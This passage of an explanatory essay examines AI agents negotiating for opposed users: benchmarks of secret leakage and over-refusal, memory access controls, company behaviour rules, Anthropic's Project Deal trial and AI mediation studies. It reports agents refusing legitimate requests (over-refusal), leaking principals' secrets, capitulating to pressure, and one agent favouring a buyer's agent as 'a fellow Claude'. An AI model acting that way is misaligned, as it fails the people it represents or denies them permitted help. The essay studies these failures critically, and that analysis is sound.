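| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells the buyer that the seller would take $12,000. |
| Capitulation | It agrees to $11,500 because the buyer threatens to walk away. |
| Posture | It mentions that the seller seems keen to sell. |
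| Authoring | It writes "willing to take $12k" in the advertisement. |
| Moderation | It names a witness who asked to stay anonymous. |
| Over-refusal | It refuses to summarise the seller's own notes for her. |

On a core set of 36 situations, nine of thirteen models failed in at most 19.5% of conversations. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, and GLM-4.6 fell between the two groups. The three worst models failed mainly by refusing too much. They missed legitimate requests in 67% of conversations and leaked information in 3%, while the nine better models missed legitimate requests in 14% and leaked information in 12%. On situations that Li and Shi wrote later, the nine better models leaked information in 18% of conversations.

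Companies have since released newer models, and whether a model fell into the better or worse group depended more on the individual release than on the company. Qwen3-32B, for example, was in the better group. Li and Shi did not test the same models on ordinary requests with no counterparty, so the three may just be cautious in general.

Li and Shi then tried to improve the models with a prompt of seven rules. Under these rules, for example, an agent should treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims it can't check, and should never offer or accept exactly its principal's limit. It should also say "I can't discuss that" instead of "I can't share their medical history", which reveals that there is a medical history. The prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, but the models that refused too often didn't improve and often got worse. It also led an agent to mistake its own principal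 for the stranger and refuse her requests in 9 of 12 trials. Labeling each message with the identity of its reader reduced this to 3 of 12.

For small models, they used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's choice of words. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model that had the seven rules. Qwen3-8B's failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 per 108 conversations when scored by one judge model, but barely changed when scored by a second. Further rounds of training reduced leaks but increased refusals, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning starting from the best version worsened the results, as did using about four times as much training data.

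Li and Shi concluded from these attempts that the trade-off is a structural limit, meaning that no method of this kind will produce a model that rarely leaks and rarely over-refuses. They also cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8. The company had dropped some training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents because that training had contributed to dishonesty, and the new model was then easier to scam. This trade-off is between honesty and resistance to hostile agents, so it only loosely supports a claim about leaks and refusals.

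### Is the trade-off permanent?

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a method that directly tests this claim. They wrote 10,298 examples, 8,161 of them for training. In the examples about secrecy, the model represents someone in a negotiation, a complaint or an application, and receives a message from the other side. It writes eight possible replies. A second model, which has not seen the private facts, reads each reply and guesses what it can about those facts.

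A judge model compares the guesses with the real facts and gives the reply a leakage score $L$, with more weight on more damaging facts. It also gives a score $U$ for how well the reply served the user's purpose. The reward is

$$R = U - 0.5L,$$

and training makes the replies that score above the average of the eight more likely. A model that refused everything would keep $L$ low but would also earn little for $U$.

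Leakage fell sharply in all three models while usefulness rose. For Llama-3.1-8B, leakage fell from 37.0% to 5.6% and usefulness rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. For Qwen3-4B, leakage fell from 57.7% to 19.0% and usefulness rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, had 11.3% leakage and 65.8% usefulness. Leakage was 22.6 points higher when Qwen3-4B was trained without the guessing step. The models do not seem to have protected secrets by lying more. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

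The other examples trained the models to ignore manipulation, such as invented endorsements of an investment. Qwen3-4B made the right decision in 53.7% of cases before training and 65.7% after.

Huang and colleagues also ran the trained Qwen3-4B on PrincipalBench. Over-refusals fell from 45 of 108 conversations (41.7%) to 12 (11.1%), and leaks fell from 13 (12.0%) to 11 (10.2%). The model became far more cooperative without leaking more, though the drop in leaks is too small to mean much.

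This does not quite refute Li and Shi, because a poor model can reduce both leaks and over-refusals before it reaches any limit. A fairer comparison is with the best models Li and Shi trained. The new model clearly beats their first distilled version of Qwen3-8B, which had 13 leaks and 32 over-refusals. But it leaks slightly more and over-refuses slightly less than their best version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had 7 leaks and 15 over-refusals, as we would expect if there were a trade-off.

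Huang and colleagues also reported results only for the core situations. Li and Shi's distilled models failed about 10 percentage points more often on the held-back situations, and the new model might do the same.

Still, "structural limit" overstates what Li and Shi found. Their largest distillation run used 480 records, a small fraction of what Huang and colleagues used, and GLM-5.3's scores on Muses-Bench show that a model can be both fairly discreet and fairly helpful. But no model has yet brought both leaks and over-refusals close to zero on PrincipalBench.

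### Keeping secrets away from the model

A company can avoid relying on the model's discretion by controlling what information the model receives. A model answers from its context, the text the software assembles for each reply. If the seller's limit is not in the context when the assistant advises the buyer, the model can neither reveal it nor use it without saying so. A filter on finished replies can't prevent this undisclosed use, because the model has already written its advice by the time the filter runs.

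The simplest method is full separation, which builds each user's context only from that user's own conversations. ChatGPT and Claude tie saved memories to an account, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). Mem0, a memory service for developers, keeps many users' memories in one database, but labels each memory with a user's identifier and retrieves only those that match the identifier in the search. Separation protects the buyer and seller from each other as long as the identifiers are right and every search applies them. However, the seller's own agent can still reveal her limit to the buyer.

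Per-user permissions work less well when people share an assistant. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose assistant learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the assistant may summarise the notes and reveal unpublished work. Complete separation would prevent this, but an assistant helping a buyer and a seller would then forget, in a private chat with the buyer, what the seller had told him in a group chat.

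Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposed attaching each memory to the people who were present when the assistant learned it. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extended the idea to summaries and later permissions. The check works in four steps:

1. When the assistant saves a fact, the software records its audience, meaning everyone who was in the conversation. If it can't identify them, it saves nothing.
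2. When the assistant combines several facts into one summary, only people who were entitled to all of them may see it.
3. Before each reply, the software works out who will read it. If it is unsure, it allows only public information.
4. It adds a fact to the context only if every reader belongs to the fact's audience, or to another audience that someone has since approved for that fact.

The basic condition for using a fact in a conversation is that everyone reading it belongs to the fact's audience. If the seller mentions £400,000 in a private chat, the assistant keeps that figure out of any conversation that includes the buyer. If she says in a group chat with the buyer that she is leaving the curtains, the assistant can also use that in the buyer's private chat.

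Liu tested the check on 10,000 simulated histories, and no forbidden fact entered any of 200,000 contexts. An ordinary relevance search put forbidden facts into 82% of its contexts. The rule excludes forbidden facts whatever the model does, so the result of zero shows that the software applied the rule correctly. The assistant also found more of the facts it was allowed to use, because forbidden ones no longer took up space in the search results.

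The check fails if the system has the wrong identity for the user, for instance because the buyer has picked up the seller's unlocked phone. It does not control what people do with facts they were allowed to hear, or stop indirect clues, such as how long a reply takes, from revealing information. In Liu's systems, forbidden text can slightly affect how the search ranks permitted facts. Some summaries are hard to trace to their sources, so Liu withheld them from everyone except the assistant's owner.

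Files raise a different problem, because the assistant may find one while working without any conversation about it. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that hides private facts in a user's project folder, for example in a half-completed loan application called "form.txt", and checks whether they reach another user's memory. Its privacy labels come from a survey of individuals, so the same kind of fact may be labelled private for one user and not for another.

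Liu designed the check for an assistant with one owner, who is allowed to see everything it has learned. If the buyer and seller share an assistant, neither can be that kind of owner, because they could then read the other's secrets.

The check could also keep the seller's own agent from leaking her limit. Because the buyer reads what her agent writes to him, the software would leave the £400,000 out of the agent's context when the two talk. The agent could not reveal the figure, but it also could not tell whether to reject an offer of £390,000, so it would have to ask the seller about each offer.

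## Is it enough to give each user a separate agent?

With separate agents, the seller's agent can hold out for £430,000 and the buyer's for £400,000, and neither has to weigh one user against the other. But both agents come from one company, much as the two advisers do in designated agency. The companies that make Claude and ChatGPT have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both documents fit separate agents better than shared ones.

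### The companies' published rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. Claude acts on behalf of its principals, who are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should still care about the interests of other people in a conversation, but it does not represent them.

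In one of their examples, which is close to the flat sale, Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent that represents someone else and may be another instance of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. So if the buyer and seller each have a Claude agent, the seller is a principal in her own agent's conversation and a counterparty in the buyer's, even though she is also Anthropic's customer.

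Honesty limits how such an agent can bargain. Askell and colleagues want Claude to "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, although it may decline to reveal things. The seller's agent can ask for £430,000 and refuse to discuss her limit. But it can't bluff, as plenty of human sellers would, by saying that she would never take less than £425,000 when it knows she would take £400,000. If both agents are Claude, neither side can bluff, but a Claude agent facing a human who bluffs can't bluff back. The same honesty gives the buyer more reason to believe the seller's agent when it says that someone else has offered £412,000.

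The constitution gives much less guidance for a conversation where the buyer and seller are both users. It ranks Anthropic, operators and users in rough order of trust, but it doesn't rank one user above another. Claude should also volunteer information a user would want, subject to conditions, and the buyer would certainly want to know the seller's limit. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to use discernment when people's roles are ambiguous, and expect to publish more detailed guidance on work involving several agents.

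An operator, such as a property website, may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude must also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and must not give deliberately weaker help while implying it is doing its best. This last rule resembles Millett's no inhibition principle. But the constitution does not specify whether £10,000 off a price counts as a basic interest, so it is unclear whether a website could tell Claude to settle every sale at the midpoint.

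OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which the company's instructions outrank those of developers, which outrank those of users. All users' messages have the same authority, and when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. That works well when one person changes her mind, but in a thread shared by the buyer and the seller, whoever wrote last would get their way. If the seller asked the assistant to propose £425,000 and the buyer then asked it to propose £405,000, under this rule the assistant should propose £405,000, at least until the seller wrote again.

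OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The revision added rules on context, which includes earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German technology press, a model should not use information merely because it is available, and should consider whether it suits the audience. Loupia (2026) retells an example in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user who mentioned her pregnancy in an earlier chat now wants a message asking colleagues to change restaurant, and ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of it.

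The same principle would keep the seller's £400,000 figure out of her agent's email to the buyer. But the example has one user and an audience, whereas a shared assistant has two users who each confide in it about the other.

OpenAI had a blunter rule for its group chats while they lasted. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group or create new memories from what people wrote there. This protected everyone's secrets, but it also meant the seller could not brief ChatGPT in private and expect it to help her in the group.

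Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude.

### A market with one company's agents on every side

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial in which Claude represented everybody. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each interview took less than ten minutes and provided the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking their users for approval.

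Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the other three markets were simulated. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The employees did not learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey about the results.

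Opus got better terms than Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice in the four markets, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average for the same item than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

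Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates would overstate how much better it bargained. In the report, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The difference of $5.55 is more than twice the estimated effect of a buyer's model, but these are simple averages over the items that sold, so a few expensive items could explain much of the difference.

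The percentage in these results can't apply to the flat, because an eighth of £415,000 is about £52,000, more than the £30,000 between the seller's limit and the buyer's. The advantage might be a much smaller share of a large price, particularly when both sides can look up recent sales.

Anthropic notes that its findings resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which also found that larger models negotiated better. In the paper's simulations, agents handled the entire sale for both a consumer and a merchant. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, so a weak agent can cost its user money even when the other side does nothing clever.

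Users could not easily make up for a weak model with better instructions. Some employees had told Claude to bargain hard, and one wanted it to "lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. However, Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which users' prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

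### Did people notice the weaker agent?

Employees rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

The equal averages are weaker evidence than they look, because opposite complaints can cancel out. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, Haiku could have made bad deals for both its buyers and its sellers and still averaged 4.

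The employees' rankings avoid this problem, but only 28 employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 ranked the market where they had Opus higher, and 11 ranked the one where they had Haiku higher. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points out of 7 higher with Opus, which could also be chance. Some employees may well have sensed that one agent had done better, but too few for this survey to detect.

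Most people probably still wouldn't notice that they had got a worse deal. A house seller, for example, makes one sale and has nothing to compare it with. The employee who sold a bike for $38 never saw the bargaining that would have brought $65. The survey showed employees the outcomes of all four markets side by side, far more than an ordinary user would see, yet 11 of the 28 still preferred what Haiku had got them.

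### May a company sell one user a better negotiator?

People already pay for better help than the other side can afford. A seller can hire an experienced lawyer while the buyer hires a cheap one, and few people would think either lawyer has cheated the buyer. An AI company could argue that its subscriptions are no different.

Unlike an AI company, the seller's lawyer usually has no business with the buyer. An AI company can sell the seller an upgrade that gives them an advantage over the buyer, who is also its customer, and then offer the buyer the same upgrade to win the advantage back. The table uses the Project Deal estimates to show roughly what each would be buying. It lists the change in an item's average price compared with both sides using Haiku, assuming that the two effects add up.

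| | Buyer uses Haiku | Buyer uses Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Haiku** | No change | $2.45 lower |
| **Seller uses Opus** | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

Each person gets a better price by upgrading, whatever the other does. If both upgrade, the price ends up almost where it started, and the company has sold two subscriptions. Both might be better off if neither could upgrade, but a person who holds back alone risks getting a worse price.

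Better models do more than bargain, which weakens this case against selling upgrades. Opus users also completed more deals, and a sale that would not otherwise have happened can benefit both sides. A better model may also spot a fault in the survey report or explain a contract more clearly. If the company could not sell its best model to anyone who is negotiating, those people would lose this help or could get it from a competitor.

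It therefore seems acceptable for a company to sell better models openly, at the same price to everyone, when the two users have come to it independently. But if a marketplace assigns an agent to every buyer and seller, as Anthropic did in its trial, it has no good reason to give one side a weaker model without telling them. It should also not switch a buyer to a smaller model mid-negotiation because he has reached a usage limit, at least not without warning him first.

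Selling an advantage against a particular person would be worse. If a company offered the buyer an upgrade because the seller was on its free plan, it would be using information from one customer's account to sell to another. Under Millett's rules, a fiduciary who set out to favour one principal in this way would be acting in bad faith.

### What the two agents still have in common

Even if the agents use identical models and have completely separate memories, the company may have its own interest in the outcome. The earlier example gives a sense of how much this could matter. In it, the buyer would pay up to £350,000, the seller's minimum could be anywhere from £280,000 to £360,000, and the buyer's best offer was £315,000.

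Now suppose the company that runs his agent takes 1% of the price if the sale goes through. At an offer of $p$ thousand pounds, its average income in thousands of pounds is

$$0.01 \times p \times \frac{p-280}{80}.$$

The company's average earnings rise with the offer, because a higher offer is both more likely to succeed and worth more to the company when it does. The company would therefore like the buyer to offer his full £350,000, even though he would then gain nothing. It earns £1,380 on average if he offers £315,000, and £3,060 if he offers £350,000.

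The buyer's agent could give her bad advice because its company earns money from the sale, even if no secret leaks. The advice could be the same whatever the seller had told her own agent, so the buyer's agent would pass the non-interference test from the earlier section. To detect the bias, a tester would have to compare its advice with that of an agent whose company earned nothing from the sale.

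A fixed subscription removes this incentive, although the company may still want users to feel successful so that they renew. A fee from one side creates a cruder bias. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of Amazon. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, can buy from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon combined this with other features in Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising affects what it recommends. The brief presents this as a conflict in Amazon's incentives and does not measure how often the agent steers shoppers.

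The agents also share the tendencies of the model they run on. In Project Deal's all-Opus market, the seller's agent suggested about $75 for the folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65 after the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference. If a model tends to split the difference, anyone who uses it can learn this and open with a more extreme figure, so a seller who asks for £10,000 more gets £5,000 more.

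If both agents run on the same model, a user could learn how the other side's agent behaves by testing her own. Suppose the model usually tells buyers to open at 8% below their limit. The seller could discover this by posing as a buyer in her own account and asking what to offer at several different limits. When an offer of £395,600 arrived, she could work out that the real buyer's limit was £430,000, even though his agent had never disclosed it. The buyer could do the same to her. This would be harder if the model varied its advice, or if the two users had agents from different companies.

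Two copies of a model may also be too friendly with each other. One employee had let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, saying the gift was for Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Nobody was harmed, one sale is little evidence of how often this happens, and Anthropic's report does not include agents from other companies for comparison. But a seller would not want her agent to bargain less hard because the buyer's agent came from the same company.

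Finally, even if separate memories stop the buyer's agent from looking up this particular seller's minimum, the company may still train its next model on thousands of sellers' private chats. Suppose that model learned that sellers in her position nearly always had a minimum between £290,000 and £310,000. The buyer's agent would then advise him to offer £310,000, which would almost certainly succeed, instead of £315,000. She would get £5,000 less because other sellers had been frank with the assistant.

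Pooled information can also help both users. If the company had learned that such sellers usually wanted between £320,000 and £340,000, the buyer would raise his offer above £315,000 and save a sale that would otherwise fail. Estate agents have always learned from past clients in this way. But an AI company can learn from far more people, and much of what they tell it would never have reached an estate agent.

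### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to deal with these conflicts. They propose that companies which develop or run AI agents for consumers should owe their users a duty of loyalty when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated. It would have at least four parts:

1. The company discloses any referral fee, shared revenue or other commercial tie that could influence the agent.
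2. It does not steer users toward its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. It uses what it learns through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. It gets the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

In the flat sale, the first two would solve much of the problem with the 1% fee, and the third would stop the company from training on the seller's chats without her agreement. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare such training to a lawyer using one client's information to benefit another, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client loses nothing.

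They doubt that existing American agency law would impose these duties by itself, partly because it requires the principal to have direct control over what the agent does. They want Congress to impose them by statute, starting with areas such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. Lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the statute, because users rarely notice that an agent has steered them and each loses too little to sue over. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would bar agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense and require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission. It was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared in August 2026.

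Legal scholars had already argued about whether a large technology company could owe this kind of loyalty. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a proposal to make companies such as Facebook fiduciaries for their users. These companies' directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if the company earns its money by exploiting users' attention and data, and that a vague new duty would leave that business model in place.

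Andrew Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that corporate law does not create this impasse. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not complain when the company complied. Many companies that manage money or give financial advice already have shareholders and owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

Tuch seems right that a company can legally owe a duty to users despite its shareholders' interests. Khan and Pozen's doubt about the business model is harder to answer, because a company whose income depends on a cut of each sale would find many ways to encourage sales without clearly breaking a rule.

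Their dispute is mainly about users and shareholders, and users with opposing interests create a further difficulty. Genasci Smith and colleagues sensibly place the duty on the company rather than its software, but this partly undoes the separation between the agents. If Anthropic is the fiduciary, it acts for both the buyer and the seller, however little their agents know about each other. The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in the Coldwell Banker case, where it held that the seller's salesperson owed duties to the buyer because the same firm represented both sides.

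The difficulty becomes smaller if the law treats two promises separately. A company can promise every user that it will not take hidden fees, steer them toward its partners or reuse their secrets. It can keep this promise even to a buyer and a seller in the same sale, because keeping it for one never requires breaking it for the other. But the company can't keep a promise to get both sides the best possible price, so that duty has to bind each agent separately, and the company must be obliged not to interfere. The four parts of the Stanford proposal don't prevent this arrangement, but they address the conflict between a company and its user, so a statute would need to deal with opposed users explicitly.

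### How would an assistant know that it had both sides?

A general chatbot has no client list to check for conflicts, so it usually can't tell when it is advising both the buyer and the seller. Such cases can't be rare. If half the adults in a city use the same assistant, and people choose it independently of whom they deal with, both sides will use it in a quarter of all sales.

To find these cases, the company would have to search users' private chats for matching addresses, names and dates. The search would miss some conflicts and flag others that don't exist, because many users never name the other person and two people might describe the same flat quite differently. Although meant to protect the seller's secret, the search would link it to the person she most wanted to keep it from. It would also use her conversation for something she never intended, which is the kind of reuse that the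 new OpenAI rules on context discourage.

If the assistant checked for conflicts and refused to advise the buyer, the refusal would tell him that the seller had used it too. The seller could also exploit the check by asking each of the three or four best assistants about her flat, so that all of them would refuse to advise the buyer. Lawyers know this trick from divorces in which one spouse consults the leading firms in town so that the other can't hire them. The buyer would lose far more from the check than he gained. Given what separate memories already prevent, a company is right not to search ordinary chats for conflicts. It should assume that the other side may be using the same assistant, and design every session so that this does little harm.

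A company that already knows both sides are its users can't use that excuse. A marketplace that supplies both agents has both users in its record of the sale. If a Muse user bought from a shop that runs Meta's Business Agent, Meta could tell without reading anyone's private chats that its software was on both sides. The company can then check for conflicts with almost no extra work, and it should at least make sure its fee doesn't depend on which user does better.

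When agents from different products deal with each other, identification could help. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent now generally logs in with its user's credentials, so the other party sees the user and not the agent. They want standards bodies to develop verifiable credentials that confirm who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised it to do. They suggest this mainly so that banks and shops can refuse unauthorised requests, but it would also let the buyer's agent discover that the same company runs the seller's agent. The two users could then decide whether they minded. Warner's draft would have the US standards institute develop such protocols, but does not yet require companies to adopt them.

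Credentials would not help with ordinary advice. If the buyer asks ChatGPT what to offer and then types the email himself, the email the seller receives won't identify the assistant that suggested the price.

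## Can a neutral assistant get both users a better deal?

When the buyer and seller have separate agents, each agent knows only its own user's secrets, so neither can spot a change that would suit both users. Suppose the two have agreed on £415,000 for a flat, with completion in twelve weeks. Completing in four weeks would save the buyer £3,000 in rent and cost the seller £1,000 in storage. If the buyer paid the seller £2,000 to complete early, each would be £1,000 better off. But neither might suggest it, the buyer for fear of looking desperate.

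A neutral intermediary could find a deal that is better for both users by talking to each of them in private. An AI model seems able to do this for terms such as dates and paperwork, at least after the users have agreed on a price. It can do much less about the price, because each user can gain by lying about the highest or lowest price they would accept.

### How mediators work

A mediator helps both sides and represents neither. The best-known American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted. It has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it.

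Mediators often meet each side alone. Under the standards, a mediator must not pass on anything from a private session, "directly or indirectly", without the consent of the person who disclosed it. If the seller tells the mediator that she would accept £400,000, the mediator cannot tell the buyer and should not hint at it by urging him to open at £401,000.

She must also be impartial, which the standards define as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and must withdraw if she can't be. She must disclose any conflict of interest, such as a past relationship with one side. She may then usually continue if everyone agrees, but if the conflict is serious enough, she must withdraw even if both sides want her to stay. Her fee should not depend on whether they settle or for how much, so a company that took 1% of the sale price would not meet this standard.

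In mediation, the two sides make the decisions and can leave at any time. A mediator must not undermine their free choice for the sake of a higher settlement rate, and she needs their consent before taking on another role in the same dispute. An assistant that coached the seller last week on hiding her limit could not simply present itself to the buyer as neutral this week. It would need a new session without access to those chats, and both users would have to know about the earlier help.

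A mediator does not advise either side on its interests. The American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), an ethics opinion, bars lawyers who work as mediators from telling a party that a proposed settlement is in her best interest, because she might mistake the mediator for her lawyer. The mediator may still give her truthful information that makes it obvious whether it is.

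Ellen Waldman, a mediator herself, criticises this distinction in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (2026). A mediator may predict that a court would award between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not add that accepting $400,000 is therefore in the person's best interest. Waldman doubts that so thin a line between information and advice protects anyone. She also objects to the idea that mediators should seek agreement no matter whose interests it serves, because she had always seen her job as helping both sides do better than they would in court.

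The ban makes more sense for an AI assistant than for a human mediator. People use the same assistant as their own adviser at other times, so a user who reads "you should accept this" has good reason to think the assistant is on her side. A neutral assistant could show the buyer and seller what similar flats have sold for and let them draw their own conclusions.

Mediators also have to be more honest than the lawyers on either side. The American Bar Association's rules let a negotiating lawyer understate how far a client would compromise, because people expect this and discount it. People tend to believe a mediator, so she must not say that an offer is the best the other side will make if she knows it isn't. She may pass on the seller's claim that £425,000 is the lowest acceptable price, but she must not suggest that she believes it if she knows it is false.

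If an assistant vouched for a seller's true claims and only reported the false ones, the buyer could tell which were false. The same would happen if it refused to pass on false claims but passed on true ones. The assistant should therefore never vouch for what either user says about a limit.

### A second deal after the first

In 1985 Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation, proposed a procedure called post-settlement settlement. Two people first negotiate a deal. A neutral third party then talks to each of them in private and proposes a new deal, which replaces the original only if both accept.

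Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this procedure with an AI model as the third party. They call the model an "information fiduciary", a third party that people can confide in because it may not use what they disclose against them. In their January 2026 experiment, 344 American adults negotiated in pairs over a fictional website address. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. They bargained by text and could make binding offers that included a price and any other terms.

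In the control condition, the first agreement was final. In the other condition, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person separately for three minutes after they reached an agreement. It had the agreement and the record of the negotiation, but not the private instructions that described each person's situation. Each person could share as much of those instructions as they liked. The model then used both interviews to write a new proposal. Each person saw it beside the original deal and privately accepted or rejected it.

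Of the 75 pairs who completed this procedure, 65 (86.7%) adopted the proposal. In nine pairs only one person accepted it, and in one pair both refused. In a survey afterwards, 319 participants who had reached an agreement rated several statements from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Without the AI stage | With the AI stage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
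| Fairness to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| How satisfied the other side seemed | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| Clarity and ease of carrying out the agreement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

The gain in satisfaction has a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 1.11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the difference in clarity was too small to distinguish from zero.

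The AI kept the agreed price in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. Its main change was to add terms that people had left out. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements included terms besides the price, while every proposal did. Seventy proposals set a closing date or payment terms, and 65 covered how to transfer the address and who would pay the fees.

### Why people might say more once the price is fixed

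The buyer might have needed the address for a product launch in two weeks. If he had said so during the negotiation, the seller could have held out for more money. Once the price was binding, she could no longer use his deadline to raise it. He could then mention the launch, and she could admit that she wanted a quick sale too.

Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions that fits this explanation. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most, and it was also the cheapest for them. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could lower the price and the buyer would get the saving. Only 42% recommended it then, compared with 94% of winning suppliers who could recommend it after the auction.

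But fixing the price does not remove every reason for secrecy. If the flat's buyer reveals that moving in early would save him £3,000, the seller could demand £2,900 to allow it, although an early move would cost her only £1,000. Confidential interviews prevent this if the assistant's proposal doesn't reveal too much. If the assistant proposed completing "before the buyer's lease ends on 30 June", the seller would learn why he was in a hurry.

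The first agreement also has to be binding. In England, an agreed house price usually binds neither side until they exchange contracts. Suppose a seller accepts an offer and, a week later, tells the assistant that she has already committed to another house. If the buyer found out, he could threaten to withdraw unless she lowered the price.

### How much does the experiment prove?

An adoption rate of 87% is striking because earlier trials of post-settlement settlement went badly. In a 1997 trial, fourteen pairs who could have improved their deals reached this stage, but only six reopened the deal and three improved it. In a larger 2016 trial, 21 of 163 pairs did so. These older systems used preferences that people had entered before negotiating, and those preferences had sometimes changed since. People also had to start bargaining again to get a better deal, whereas Yang and Nyarko's participants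 only had to talk for three minutes and then accept or refuse.

However, they risked little by accepting. The sale was fictional, and nobody had to carry out the new terms. In a real sale, the seller might consider a promise to help with the transfer more carefully. Each person received $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement, and they were told that they were not competing with their partner for the bonus. They were also told that it depended on all the terms, which could have made a longer agreement seem safer.

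The control group had no second stage. The other group got an interview, some attention and a proposal from a system they knew was looking for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that any of these could have raised satisfaction by itself.

The larger uncertainty is whether the AI needed the confidential information people gave it. Most of the original agreements contained only a price, so a standard form with blanks for the payment date, the transfer and the fees might have improved them almost as much. Publicity or public recognition was the most common topic in the interviews. It came up in 109 of 152, but only 29 people clearly wanted it. A better test would compare the AI's proposals with ones it wrote from the original agreement alone. Another group could have the same interviews before agreeing on a price, to check whether people really disclose less at that stage.

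The experiment is good evidence that people will let an AI fill gaps in a deal without reopening the price. This is useful because people often miss even the terms that both sides want. Yang and Nyarko cite a review of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on some issue missed it in about one in five agreements.

### Can an AI calm a dispute?

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tried a harder situation, in which the two sides were already angry. A buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller refused a refund, saying the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They could negotiate over the refund, both reviews and apologies.

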